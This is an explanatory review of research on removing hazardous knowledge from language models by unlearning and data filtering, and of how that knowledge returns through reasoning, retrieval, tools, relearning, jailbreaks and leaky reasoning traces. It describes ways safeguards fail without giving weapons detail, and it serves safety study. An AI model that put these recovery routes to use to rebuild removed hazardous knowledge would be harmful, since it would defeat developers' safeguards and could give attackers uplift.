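# Whether AI systems can rebuild hazardous knowledge that was removed from them

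## How knowledge is removed from a model, and how it might return

Knowledge removal is the attempt to leave an AI model without certain knowledge, usually so that nobody can use the model to help make a biological or chemical weapon or mount a cyberattack. Developers either keep documents on the subject out of the training data, or train the model as usual and then alter it until it no longer answers questions on the subject. The more common safeguard is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around refusals. A model that lacks the knowledge should be unable to provide it even when given such a prompt.

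A capable model might regain the removed knowledge without anyone changing the model itself. It could work out the missing facts from related ones, read them in a document, or obtain them by running software.

### Where a model's knowledge sits

A language model is a neural network, a large set of connected units that takes in text and produces more text. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which training adjusts over billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge. This knowledge isn't stored in separate entries like rows in a database, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can cleanly find one item in the weights and delete it.

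A model can also draw on knowledge outside its weights. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) count all the information available to a model as its knowledge, including the text in its prompt and any evidence it can retrieve. Text in the prompt matters because of in-context learning, a language model's ability to take up a task from a description without being trained on it. Retrieval matters more as developers turn models into agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a model plus software, known as scaffolding, that connects it to a web browser, a memory and other programs, for example.

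Both kinds of removal act on the weights. The prompt and the tools stay as they were.

### Unlearning and data filtering

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Researchers first developed it in response to privacy law, to remove one person's data from a model without training a new one from scratch. For hazardous knowledge, developers usually work from a forget set, which is text representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text representing what it should keep. They then commonly train the model a little further on both. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) write the quantity that this training minimises as L = L_forget + αL_retain. The first term shrinks as the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on forget-set text move towards those of a novice in the subject. The second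 shrinks as its activations on retain-set text stay close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of this second term. In their tests, the training also removed some knowledge that the model was meant to keep. Scores on general biology and computer science held up well, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell a long way.

In data filtering, developers use classifiers or other filters to remove documents on a topic from the training data before training the model, so there is nothing to undo afterwards. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering such large datasets is costly, that filters make errors, that internet text is in many languages, and that whether a document is harmful often depends on context. They also report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Developers have to choose filtering before the most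 expensive stage of training begins, which is one reason there are few public test cases. The main one is a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data.

After filtering removes documents, a model can still learn the same content from other sources. Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its data contained no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse. The model could still draw a close likeness of him because the data included people's own photographs in which he appeared. The boundaries of a hazardous subject are harder to define than those of a cartoon character.

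### Suppressed or absent

A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the answer or may only have stopped producing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of forgetting. The weakest is behavioural suppression, where the model stops producing the outputs but may retain the knowledge, and an unusual prompt may bring it out. The second is a partial weakening of the model's internal representations. The third is true forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The survey calls this an open challenge for large models.

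Researchers disagree about when knowledge has been erased from a model rather than concealed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger recovers the capability without changing the weights, and as erased if none does. By that standard the main unlearning methods do erase knowledge, though the paper accepts that light further training can bring some of it back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues instead that existing methods create an illusion of forgetting. It separates the part of a model that builds internal representations from the decoder, which turns them into words, and derives a bound for each. Information about a fact can be close to zero in the output while a fixed amount remains in the representations, however the decoder is changed. This is a strong argument against any method that works mainly at the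 output end, but it is less decisive against methods that alter the earlier layers, where the representations have to be examined directly.

Further training can help test whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only suppressed it. If a developer trains an unlearned model on the deleted subject and it then answers well, the training may have taught it the subject again. If it answers well after training on something unrelated, the knowledge must have still been in the model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that supposedly erased knowledge stayed detectable in the weights and resurfaced after training on other data, as the network drifted back towards its original encoding. The paper leaves larger, practical models to future work, but Bogen and colleagues cite the same kind of recovery in a language model that had unlearned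 biohazard material.

When a model with search tools answers a question about knowledge that was supposed to have been removed, it may have found the answer in the search results, or the results may have cued knowledge it still held. Only the first case is evidence about whether a model can rebuild what it has lost.

### The WMDP benchmark

Most public work on the subject measures removal with one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published in 2024. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions and calls its unlearning method RMU, while another version of the paper has 4,157 and calls the method CUT. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, counts 1,273 of the 3,668 questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

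Li and colleagues built the questions from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would go through. The biology questions follow a project from idea to testing and cover areas such as past bioweapons programmes, virology and the engineering of viruses. The cybersecurity questions run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after a break-in, with the most emphasis on finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The chemistry questions cover sourcing, making, checking, moving and deploying dangerous compounds. The researchers applied unlearning only to biology and cybersecurity because they were unsure whether unlearning chemistry was worth the loss of general ability.

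The questions are meant to leave out the dangerous knowledge itself, because a public test containing it could teach it. They ask about proxy knowledge, which the paper describes as precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. Experts flagged sensitive questions, two further specialists checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export rules. This approach works only if a model that loses the proxy knowledge also loses the dangerous knowledge. Some evidence suggests that it does. Two models were also tested on 122 biology questions that had been withheld as too sensitive, and they scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

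A low score came to count as evidence of removal partly because the test measures knowledge, so a model that fails it probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker. The converse does not hold, as Li and colleagues point out, because a model may pass and still be unable to combine what it knows. The first results also looked good. In the 4,157-question version, unlearning lowered the 34-billion-parameter model Yi's score from 76.3% to 30.9% in biology and from 45.8% to 29.2% in cybersecurity, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. Li and colleagues then looked for hidden knowledge using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes did little better than chance at finding the right answers. An automated attack that broke the original model's refusals in under 50 steps got only gibberish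 from the unlearned model after 2,500, though it was tried on only one prompt from each subject.

WMDP is now both a proxy for hazardous knowledge and a benchmark for unlearning, according to its page in Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests from the UK government. These uses differ slightly, because a model that breaks down whenever a subject comes up will score at chance whether or not the facts are still in its weights. Bogen and colleagues also object that multiple-choice questions don't cover the case that matters here, in which a user brings material to the model and reasons with it at length. A low WMDP score is decent evidence about what a model can state unaided, but the benchmark doesn't test what the model can work out or look up.

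### Three routes back

Reconstruction means producing removed knowledge during use, without changing the model's weights. A model can do this through reasoning, retrieval, or tools and code.

A model may be able to rebuild deleted knowledge by reasoning from what it has kept. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that holds that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer who deletes "tiger" has to keep "big" and "striped" so that the model can still deal with zebras, and anyone can then restore the concept by describing a big, striped cat. With facts, the model may not need a description. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a deleted fact can often be recovered by reasoning in several steps over related knowledge. Researchers use the term deep unlearning for removal that prevents this, so that the target fact no longer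 follows from the facts that remain. Such removal can require deleting a lot of useful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry course is enough to derive formulas for some toxic molecules, and few people want a model without that chemistry. Models' reasoning has also improved quickly since these arguments first appeared. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, models trained to work through intermediate steps had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

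In retrieval, the model receives the missing knowledge as text, which a user may paste in or the system may fetch from the web or a database. When an agent finds the text, this is tool-mediated recovery. Shumailov and colleagues call the return of removed knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning", and write it as M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X), where M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and X the removed material. This means that, given the right context, the unlearned model answers much as the original did. They argue that this would hold even for perfect unlearning, because a model that never saw the material can still learn from a prompt, and they conclude that developers will also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. The paper gives examples but no measurements, so experiments are needed to show how closely the unlearned model's answers match the original's.

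The route through tools and code gives an agent answers that nobody has written down in a form it can fetch. The agent can run a calculation, write and test a program, or operate specialised scientific software. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) describes the general worry in its title. A search engine is also a tool, and a working agent will mix all three routes in a single task. It is still useful to separate answers that already existed as text from those that had to be computed, because calculations are harder for a developer to block than documents.

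Jailbreaks and relearning are often discussed alongside rebuilding because they can also get hazardous answers out of a model, but neither shows that a model can rebuild knowledge it lacks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. It works on knowledge the model still has, so a successful jailbreak shows that the removal only suppressed that knowledge. Relearning puts removed knowledge back through further training, which changes the weights, so its success shows that the removal does not survive training. Relearning is a serious problem for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and Li and colleagues concede that their method does not prevent it.

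### Uplift

Even a complete recovery may not matter much if the user could have found the same knowledge without the model. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI system than with the best alternative, usually the internet. Uplift studies measure this by giving people the same task with and without the system. Bengio and colleagues note that law and treaties restrict research on actual weapons, so researchers often set harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

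Removing the facts that an agent can most easily recover by searching achieves the least, because the user could have searched for them too. Removal is more worthwhile for facts that no search turns up. An agent would mostly have to rebuild those through reasoning or computation.

The division no longer holds once help beyond supplying facts is counted. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than with search alone, and can supply some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally learn by working in a laboratory. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe from elsewhere and needs only its difficult points explained. An unlearned model that can explain a public document to a beginner may restore much of the help that the developer meant to remove, even though the document was already available.

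A report that a model has "recovered" removed knowledge can mean very different things, depending on whether the knowledge was really gone, how it could have returned, and what came back. The result might range from picking the right letter on a multiple-choice test to giving help that a person could not have found elsewhere.

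## Deducing a removed fact from the facts a model keeps

Reasoning is the only way to recover removed knowledge using just the facts a model has kept, without documents or tools. A developer can delete a fact but leave in place everything that implies it. Anyone who extracts the remaining facts from the model, or gets the model to combine them, can then work out the deleted one.

### Axioms and theorems

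Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which combine them. In their tiger and zebra example, "big" and "striped" are axioms, and the tiger is a theorem built partly from them. Deleting the theorem leaves its axioms in place, because permitted theorems such as the zebra also depend on them.

Shumailov and colleagues claim that even perfect unlearning fails here. They mean exact unlearning, the field's strictest standard, which requires a model to be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the deleted material. A model that never saw anything about tigers already meets that standard, so no unlearning method could do better, yet a user can still describe a tiger to it. The researchers add that it is hard to foresee which harmless facts will combine into a harmful one, so a developer can't easily list what to delete. They also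 expect the filters they call for to have limits, since whether a question is harmful can depend on its context.

In the tiger example, the user helps the model by supplying the description. The developer faces a harder case when the model already holds all the premises.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, put that case into formal terms. They write a fact as two objects and a relation, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), which means that Camila's child is Wyatt. K is the set of facts that the model holds, and R is a set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) is K together with everything that follows from it, however often one applies the rules. A method that removes a set of facts U deeply unlearns the target fact k if

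k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

In words, nobody can derive k from what is left. If a method removes k itself but fails this test, the unlearning is superficial.

A method could pass by deleting everything, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set, U*. Removing U* blocks the target, and removing only part of it does not. One target can have several such sets. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, counted for whichever set it came closest to covering:

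recall = max over U* of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that same set that survive:

accuracy = |(K \ U*) \ U| / |K \ U*|

Suppose a model holds three facts: Camila's child is Wyatt (the target), Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier. The only rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Two minimal sets of facts can be removed to prevent the model from deducing the target. One contains the target and the marriage, and the other contains the target and Xavier's fatherhood.

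A method that deletes only the target removes one of the two facts in either set. Its recall is 1/2, and it fails because Wyatt's parentage still follows from the other two facts. A method that deletes the target and the fatherhood removes all of one set, so its recall is 2/2 = 1. Its accuracy is also 1, since the marriage is the only fact outside that set and it survives. If the method had deleted all three facts, its recall would still be 1 but its accuracy would be 0. Any recall below 1 leaves the target derivable, so even a recall of 0.9 fails by the strict definition.

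### An invented family

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relations and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules connecting the family relations. They trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts: GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b. They had first considered using real knowledge bases, but found them too incomplete. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not the reverse. It was also hard to find prompts that reliably showed whether a model held a given real-world fact.

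They then tried to make each model forget a single family relation, and repeated this for 55 relations with four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the target text becomes less likely. Negative preference optimisation does much the same but keeps the model from drifting too far from the original. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it over-learns the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Who's Harry Potter makes a similar subtraction, but from the probabilities the model assigns to the next word.

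No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which had an accuracy of 0.77 once recall reached 0.8. To forget one fact, the model lost 23% of the facts it should have kept. When the researchers instead required accuracy of at least 0.8, the best recall was 0.75. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage. The losses came from trying to remove the supporting facts as well, and a single target can require removing more than ten of them. The lost facts were mostly other family relations. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones.

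These results are weaker evidence against unlearning than they first appear, because the methods received only the target fact, with no information about what supported it. The researchers also asked about each fact separately and used a program to apply the rules, so recall measures what an outsider could deduce from a model's answers, not whether the model would make the deduction itself. The two larger models did somewhat better than the smaller ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of how facts connect.

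### Uncertain inferences

The rules in the invented family have no exceptions, but facts about the world often support each other more loosely. A model that has unlearned who runs a company may still retain the facts that a certain person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. Together, these facts are good evidence, though not proof, that the person is the chief executive.

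Wei and colleagues use this example in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which replaces the yes-or-no test with a graded one. A judge f rates how strongly the remaining facts G support the target e, and unlearning succeeds at level γ if f(G, e) ≤ γ. The researchers took 200 facts known to each of two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, from an encyclopaedic database and applied five unlearning methods. They then asked the unlearned models about related facts up to three steps away. Another model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the facts that the unlearned models confirmed with enough confidence supported the target.

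In most cases, counting the related facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%, and in more than half of them by over 30%. One model had largely lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. Unlearning looked more effective when the researchers left out facts in which the models had low confidence. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on a sample of 50 targets.

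However, the judge's task is easier than a real attacker's, because the judge is given the target fact and rates the evidence for it, while an attacker has to deduce the fact without knowing the answer. Someone who had only the two Brookfield clues might guess the right architects, or might guess that the firm had designed some other building for the same owner.

### Cutting the supporting paths

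If unlearning fails because the supporting facts stay in the model, a developer could try to find and delete some of them too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) does this in three steps, using facts from the Harry Potter novels.

The method searches for paths from the target fact's subject to its object. It prompts the model for people and things related to the subject, then for whatever is related to those, until it reaches the object. The model's answers omit much of what it stores, so the method also decodes names from activations in the model's middle layers. This raised the number of usable paths by 18% on Qwen3.5-27B and by 66% on Gemma4-31B. A language model then discards paths that connect the subject and object without supporting the target fact.

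The last step is to find the minimum cut of the remaining network of facts, which is the set of facts that breaks every path when removed and in which the model has the least total confidence. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings follows from Arthur being the father of both, and also from Molly being the mother of both. The method has to remove one of the two facts about Arthur and one of the two about Molly, and in each pair it picks the one in which the model has less confidence. It then runs an ordinary unlearning algorithm on the target and the chosen facts together.

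The experiment applied five unlearning algorithms to 100 target facts for each model. The forgetting score below approaches 1 as the model loses confidence in at least one fact on each supporting path. Each figure is an average over the five algorithms.

| What the algorithm deletes | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: reasoning score |
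|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Target only | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut causes nearly as much forgetting as deleting every supporting fact, and it does less damage. It still changes about a fifth of the model's answers on nearby facts, but it barely affects general knowledge and reasoning. On Gemma, the gain over deleting only the target is larger, but forgetting still reaches only 0.63, and reasoning declines more. Deleting every supporting fact from Gemma with gradient ascent reduced its scores for nearby facts and for reasoning to zero.

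The method can cut only the paths it finds. Its search found at least one path for 96% of targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma, but on Gemma it kept 1,376 paths, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels kept 2,794. Forgetting also weakened as the list of targets grew. On Qwen the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a hazardous subject contains far more than 200 facts. The model's confidence in a fact is also a questionable measure of what is lost by deleting it. A model may be unsure of a fact that its users badly need, and the minimum cut would treat deleting it as a small loss.

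### Questions that take several steps

Other researchers ask the unlearned model the indirect questions. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. For instance, if a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask it which continent his country of citizenship is on. The questions take six logical forms. Some chain facts together, as this one does, while others require the model to eliminate alternatives or reason backwards from a false consequence. The researchers tried six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and scored each method as 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before).

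The same removal could score well or badly depending on the form of the question. With the task vector method on Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 63.5% for chains but 27.6% for backward reasoning. Answers to questions solved by elimination were among the hardest to suppress with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and task vectors. A few scores were negative. After a method that turns the model's attention away from key words, Llama scored −54.8% on questions that apply a general rule to a case, meaning it answered them more accurately than before.

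Little of this is evidence of reconstruction. The attention method scored only 5.8% on direct questions to the same model, so most of the knowledge was never removed. The questions also cover consequences of the removed fact, which a model may store separately. For example, it could have learned that Louis Joseph was European without deducing it from his connection to France. The benchmark does show that a test of direct questions and simple chains will overrate many unlearning methods. Its results also show a trade-off between forgetting and reasoning ability. On the Wikidata facts, the method that removed them most thoroughly from Llama halved the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

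### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer, and removed material can appear there too. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU, the method published with the WMDP benchmark, to two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Accuracy on the final answers fell to about 31%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. But when another model checked the traces, it found relevant knowledge in 19.7% of them for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31.2% for the 14-billion one. These figures include traces that brought in a related fact or ruled out one wrong option, as well as those that pointed to the right answer. Making the model start with an empty trace hardly helped, and 18.9% of the smaller model's traces still leaked relevant knowledge. *GUARD* (2026) also describes how easily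 sensitive information leaks through the trace when unlearning has suppressed only the answer.

Unlearning also damaged reasoning ability. The 14-billion-parameter model's average on three mathematics and science tests fell from 65.7% to 48.9%. It scored zero on all three when negative preference optimisation was used instead of RMU. These tests measure the general skill that people use the models for, whereas a developer might welcome some loss of reasoning about a hazardous subject.

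Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, R²MU, which adds two terms to the training objective. One pushes the model's activations on traces about the forget set towards random values, and the other holds its activations on mathematical reasoning close to the original. With both terms, leakage in the traces fell to 1% on the smaller model and zero on the larger, and the larger model's reasoning average recovered to 63.0%. Without the second term, the smaller model could no longer solve any of the problems in the reasoning tests.

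Later work raises doubts about whether R²MU's low leakage reflects forgetting. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, tested R²MU on reasoning models that had learned biographies of invented authors. On 95% to 100% of questions about the authors to be forgotten, the trace collapsed into incoherent or repetitive text, usually with no final answer. Wang and colleagues count a trace as successful forgetting if its content is irrelevant, so a collapsed trace would pass. The two studies used different questions, so collapse may not explain the earlier result, but low leakage alone can't rule it out. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) also warns that measurements of unlearning on reasoning models can be confounded.

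Maccoby and Wang's own method does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence. At the first leak, the system cuts the trace off, inserts a vector learned in advance, and lets the model continue, normally to a polite "I don't know". No answers leaked in their tests, even when they combined several facts into one indirect question, but on those questions the trace score for the smallest forget set fell to 0.92, where 1 means no leakage. The method is closer to the output filter that Shumailov and colleagues call for than to knowledge removal, since the knowledge remains in the model. It could suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a user running an open-weight model could leave the classifier out.

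None of these studies separates traces in which the model recalls a removed fact from traces in which it works the fact out. Both count as leaks, but the model reconstructs the fact only when it works it out.

### From family trees to science

Kinship is a convenient subject because 48 rules cover it, but those rules are exact only in the invented family. In a real family, the rule that makes Wyatt Camila's child would be wrong if Camila were his stepmother. In chemistry or biology, nobody can write out the full set of rules, and a conclusion may depend on quantities, conditions and exceptions that don't fit into a triple of two objects and a relation.

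A scientific fact is harder to remove than a fact about an invented family, and also harder to rebuild. Developers have no complete list of the facts that could be used to deduce it, and many of those facts will be ordinary textbook science. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) counts the management of such dual-use knowledge, which has both good and harmful uses, among the main reasons why unlearning can't be a comprehensive safety solution. Rebuilding is harder because the premises in an experimental science often only narrow the possibilities, while the premises about the family settle the answer. Someone has to find or produce data to choose between the remaining possibilities. A model might propose several plausible answers but be unable to tell which is correct unless it can look up the missing measurement. Tests on family trees therefore probably overstate how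 reliably a model could rebuild a scientific fact by reasoning alone. They probably also understate how much a developer would have to delete to prevent it.

Tests on real scientific claims have so far measured whether forgetting carries over to other questions about the same claim, which is simpler than testing deduction. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from published papers, applied unlearning with one set and tested the model on the other. On computer science claims, one method lowered OLMo-3-7B's exact-match score from 94.2% to 58.2% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other set. Forgetting did carry over in some runs, but it also reduced the model's general performance. A Llama model's score on the second set of medical questions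 fell from 56.5% to 15.4%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.8% to 47.3%. If forgetting seldom spreads from one wording of a claim to another, it is unlikely to spread to the separate facts from which the claim follows.

One direct test is to remove a scientific result and everything that leads to it from a model, then check whether the model can derive the result again. Yang (2025) proposes this in *Unlearning as Ablation* as a way to find out whether models can make discoveries or only recall them. The material to remove, which Yang calls the forget-closure, includes statements and proofs of the result, paraphrases, intermediate lemmas and indirect chains of reasoning. The model would then receive only basic axioms and tools. Yang suggests starting with mathematics and algorithms, where a proof checker or hidden test cases can settle whether the model has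 succeeded, and says physics, chemistry and biology would need their own forms of verification. The paper reports no experiment. Running one would require unlearning that reliably removes the whole forget-closure. With present methods, a model that passed might have remembered the answer.

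## Deriving what the training data never stated

A developer can filter out the training documents that state a hazardous fact, but the remaining documents may still hint at it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could infer a censored fact from hints spread across many documents. They studied inference during training, when the model neither writes out its reasoning nor looks anything up.

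A model that derived a removed fact during training would undo the filtering before anyone used the model. Unlike in reconstruction, the fact would be stored in the model's weights, so a closed-book test could detect it if the testers knew what to ask.

### The unnamed city

Treutlein and colleagues call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to generalise from many observations, and out-of-context because those observations appear only in training, never in the prompt. In their notation, a hidden fact z determines a set of training documents D and a set of test questions Q. The questions differ in form from the documents, so a model that answers Q well without D in its prompt must have inferred z during training.

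In one experiment, researchers further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and directions between known cities and five unnamed ones. One training example gives the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 km. No training example identifies City 50337 as Paris, but the distances together fit only Paris. The researchers used known cities at least 2,000 km away so that the model couldn't infer the location from a nearby city. They also added noise to the distances so that it couldn't match them to memorised figures. Each unnamed city had 5,045 training examples.

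When the researchers then asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer questions about local food, putting 57% probability on the right option when the wrong ones came from neighbouring countries. They were less reliable on the training task itself when asked for distances to nearby cities, which the training data had left out.

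The other four tasks replace the city with a different kind of hidden fact.

| Task | Training examples | What the model has to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances to known cities | Which city a code stands for | GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Answers distinguished a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models, but absolute accuracy was low |
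| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | GPT-3.5 defined most of the simple functions but struggled with those that both multiply and add |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, with no names | Which two functions produced them | GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 put 80% probability on the right value |

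A model asked to define an unknown function might well answer "x + 14" whatever it has learned. To account for lucky answers, the baseline was how often the model gave that definition when asked about one of the other functions. The models beat the baselines on all five tasks, sometimes only slightly. On questions that required combining two inferred functions, they beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function after the other and by 20% when adding or subtracting them.

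Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, again without letting it reason in writing. The model did worse this way on every task and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. They conclude that models probably infer the hidden fact during training, since the models seem unable to infer it by recalling examples when questioned.

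GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. They still thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety, because the inferences would be much more complex. The researchers' training sets also contained little besides evidence about the hidden facts, whereas in ordinary training data any hints are mixed in with irrelevant documents. However, they add that the variety of ordinary data might make the inference easier.

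### Two facts or thousands of examples

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported much more negative results in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*. They invented people with names such as XenoGlimmer and BlissfulHarbor and trained models on facts about when they were born. A model might learn that BlissfulHarbor was born in 2010 and that XenoGlimmer was born in the same year, and then be asked when XenoGlimmer was born.

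Llama2-13B, the main model in the study, answered such questions correctly 5% of the time, no better than guessing among the 20 possible years. It scored 100% when the researchers put both facts in the prompt. Placing the two facts next to each other in the training text raised the score only to 6%. Four other models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, had the same difficulty.

The obstacle seems to be recall more than logic. After Hu and colleagues trained the model to state the relevant facts before answering, it could tell whether two people shared a birth year 93.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same training raised the score to only 7.5% on questions like the XenoGlimmer one, where the model had to recall who shared a birth year with XenoGlimmer and never managed to.

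These findings are compatible with the Paris result. Working out that City 50337 is Paris makes thousands of other distances easier to predict, so training pushes the model towards that conclusion. XenoGlimmer's birth year helps predict little else, and the model can do well in training by memorising each fact separately. If this explanation is right, a model is most likely to recover a censored fact when that fact helps predict much of the remaining text. It is less likely to learn one during training that follows only from two sentences in unrelated documents, although it might still combine the two sentences later if it reasons in writing.

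### Later results

Experiments in 2025 with newer models also had mixed results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training included no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which it appeared to have behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked the model its name. It could identify Pangolin but mostly failed on the other two. Seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels even made it less likely to answer "Axolotl".

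Models seem to pick up general traits from narrow examples more readily than they pick up technical facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several cases from 2025. One model, after training on insecure code, could state that the code it wrote was insecure. Another, after learning to give 19th-century names for birds, behaved more generally as if it were living in that century. No training document stated what these models inferred, but they inferred ways of behaving, which have much less detail than a hazardous technical fact.

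Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what changes inside Google's Gemma 3 12B when it learns the city and function tasks. In many cases, the extra training effectively added a single fixed vector to the model's activations, which steers it towards a general concept. When they trained such a vector directly and left the weights unchanged, it worked at least as well as ordinary training on these tasks. They hypothesize that the model already has a representation of, say, Tokyo, connected to all its other information about the city, and that training attaches the code name to that representation.

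This weakens the Paris experiment as evidence about filtered models. GPT-3.5's training data included a great deal about Paris, so once it had identified the city behind the code name, it could draw on existing knowledge of the country and the food. A model trained on filtered data may have no existing concept to connect to the code name. The functions task is a somewhat better analogy, because GPT-3.5 also did well on functions such as x + 883, which can't have appeared often in its training data, but these are still simple combinations of familiar operations. Wang, Engels and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis, and some of their findings complicate it. For example, the vectors that the model learned for functions bore little resemblance to the difference between its activations for the real concept and for the code name.

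### Removing a result and asking for it again

In 2025, Yang proposed a more direct test of whether a model can rebuild missing knowledge, but left it for others to run. For example, a developer would remove explanations of the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a string of characters in a longer text, along with code for it and paraphrases of both. The model would then have to devise an efficient method from first principles, and the developer would run its program on difficult hidden test cases and check how the running time grows. For a theorem, the model would have to write a proof that passes a checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step.

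Leakage makes the outcome hard to interpret, because a hidden remnant of the deleted material would be enough to let the model fill gaps instead of working through a hard derivation. A success counts only if the model didn't use such remnants, so Yang would audit the model as well as its answer. The audits include paraphrased and multi-step questions, probes of the model's activations, and a little further training to see whether the knowledge returns. Any of these can reveal a leak, but passing them all would not prove there was none.

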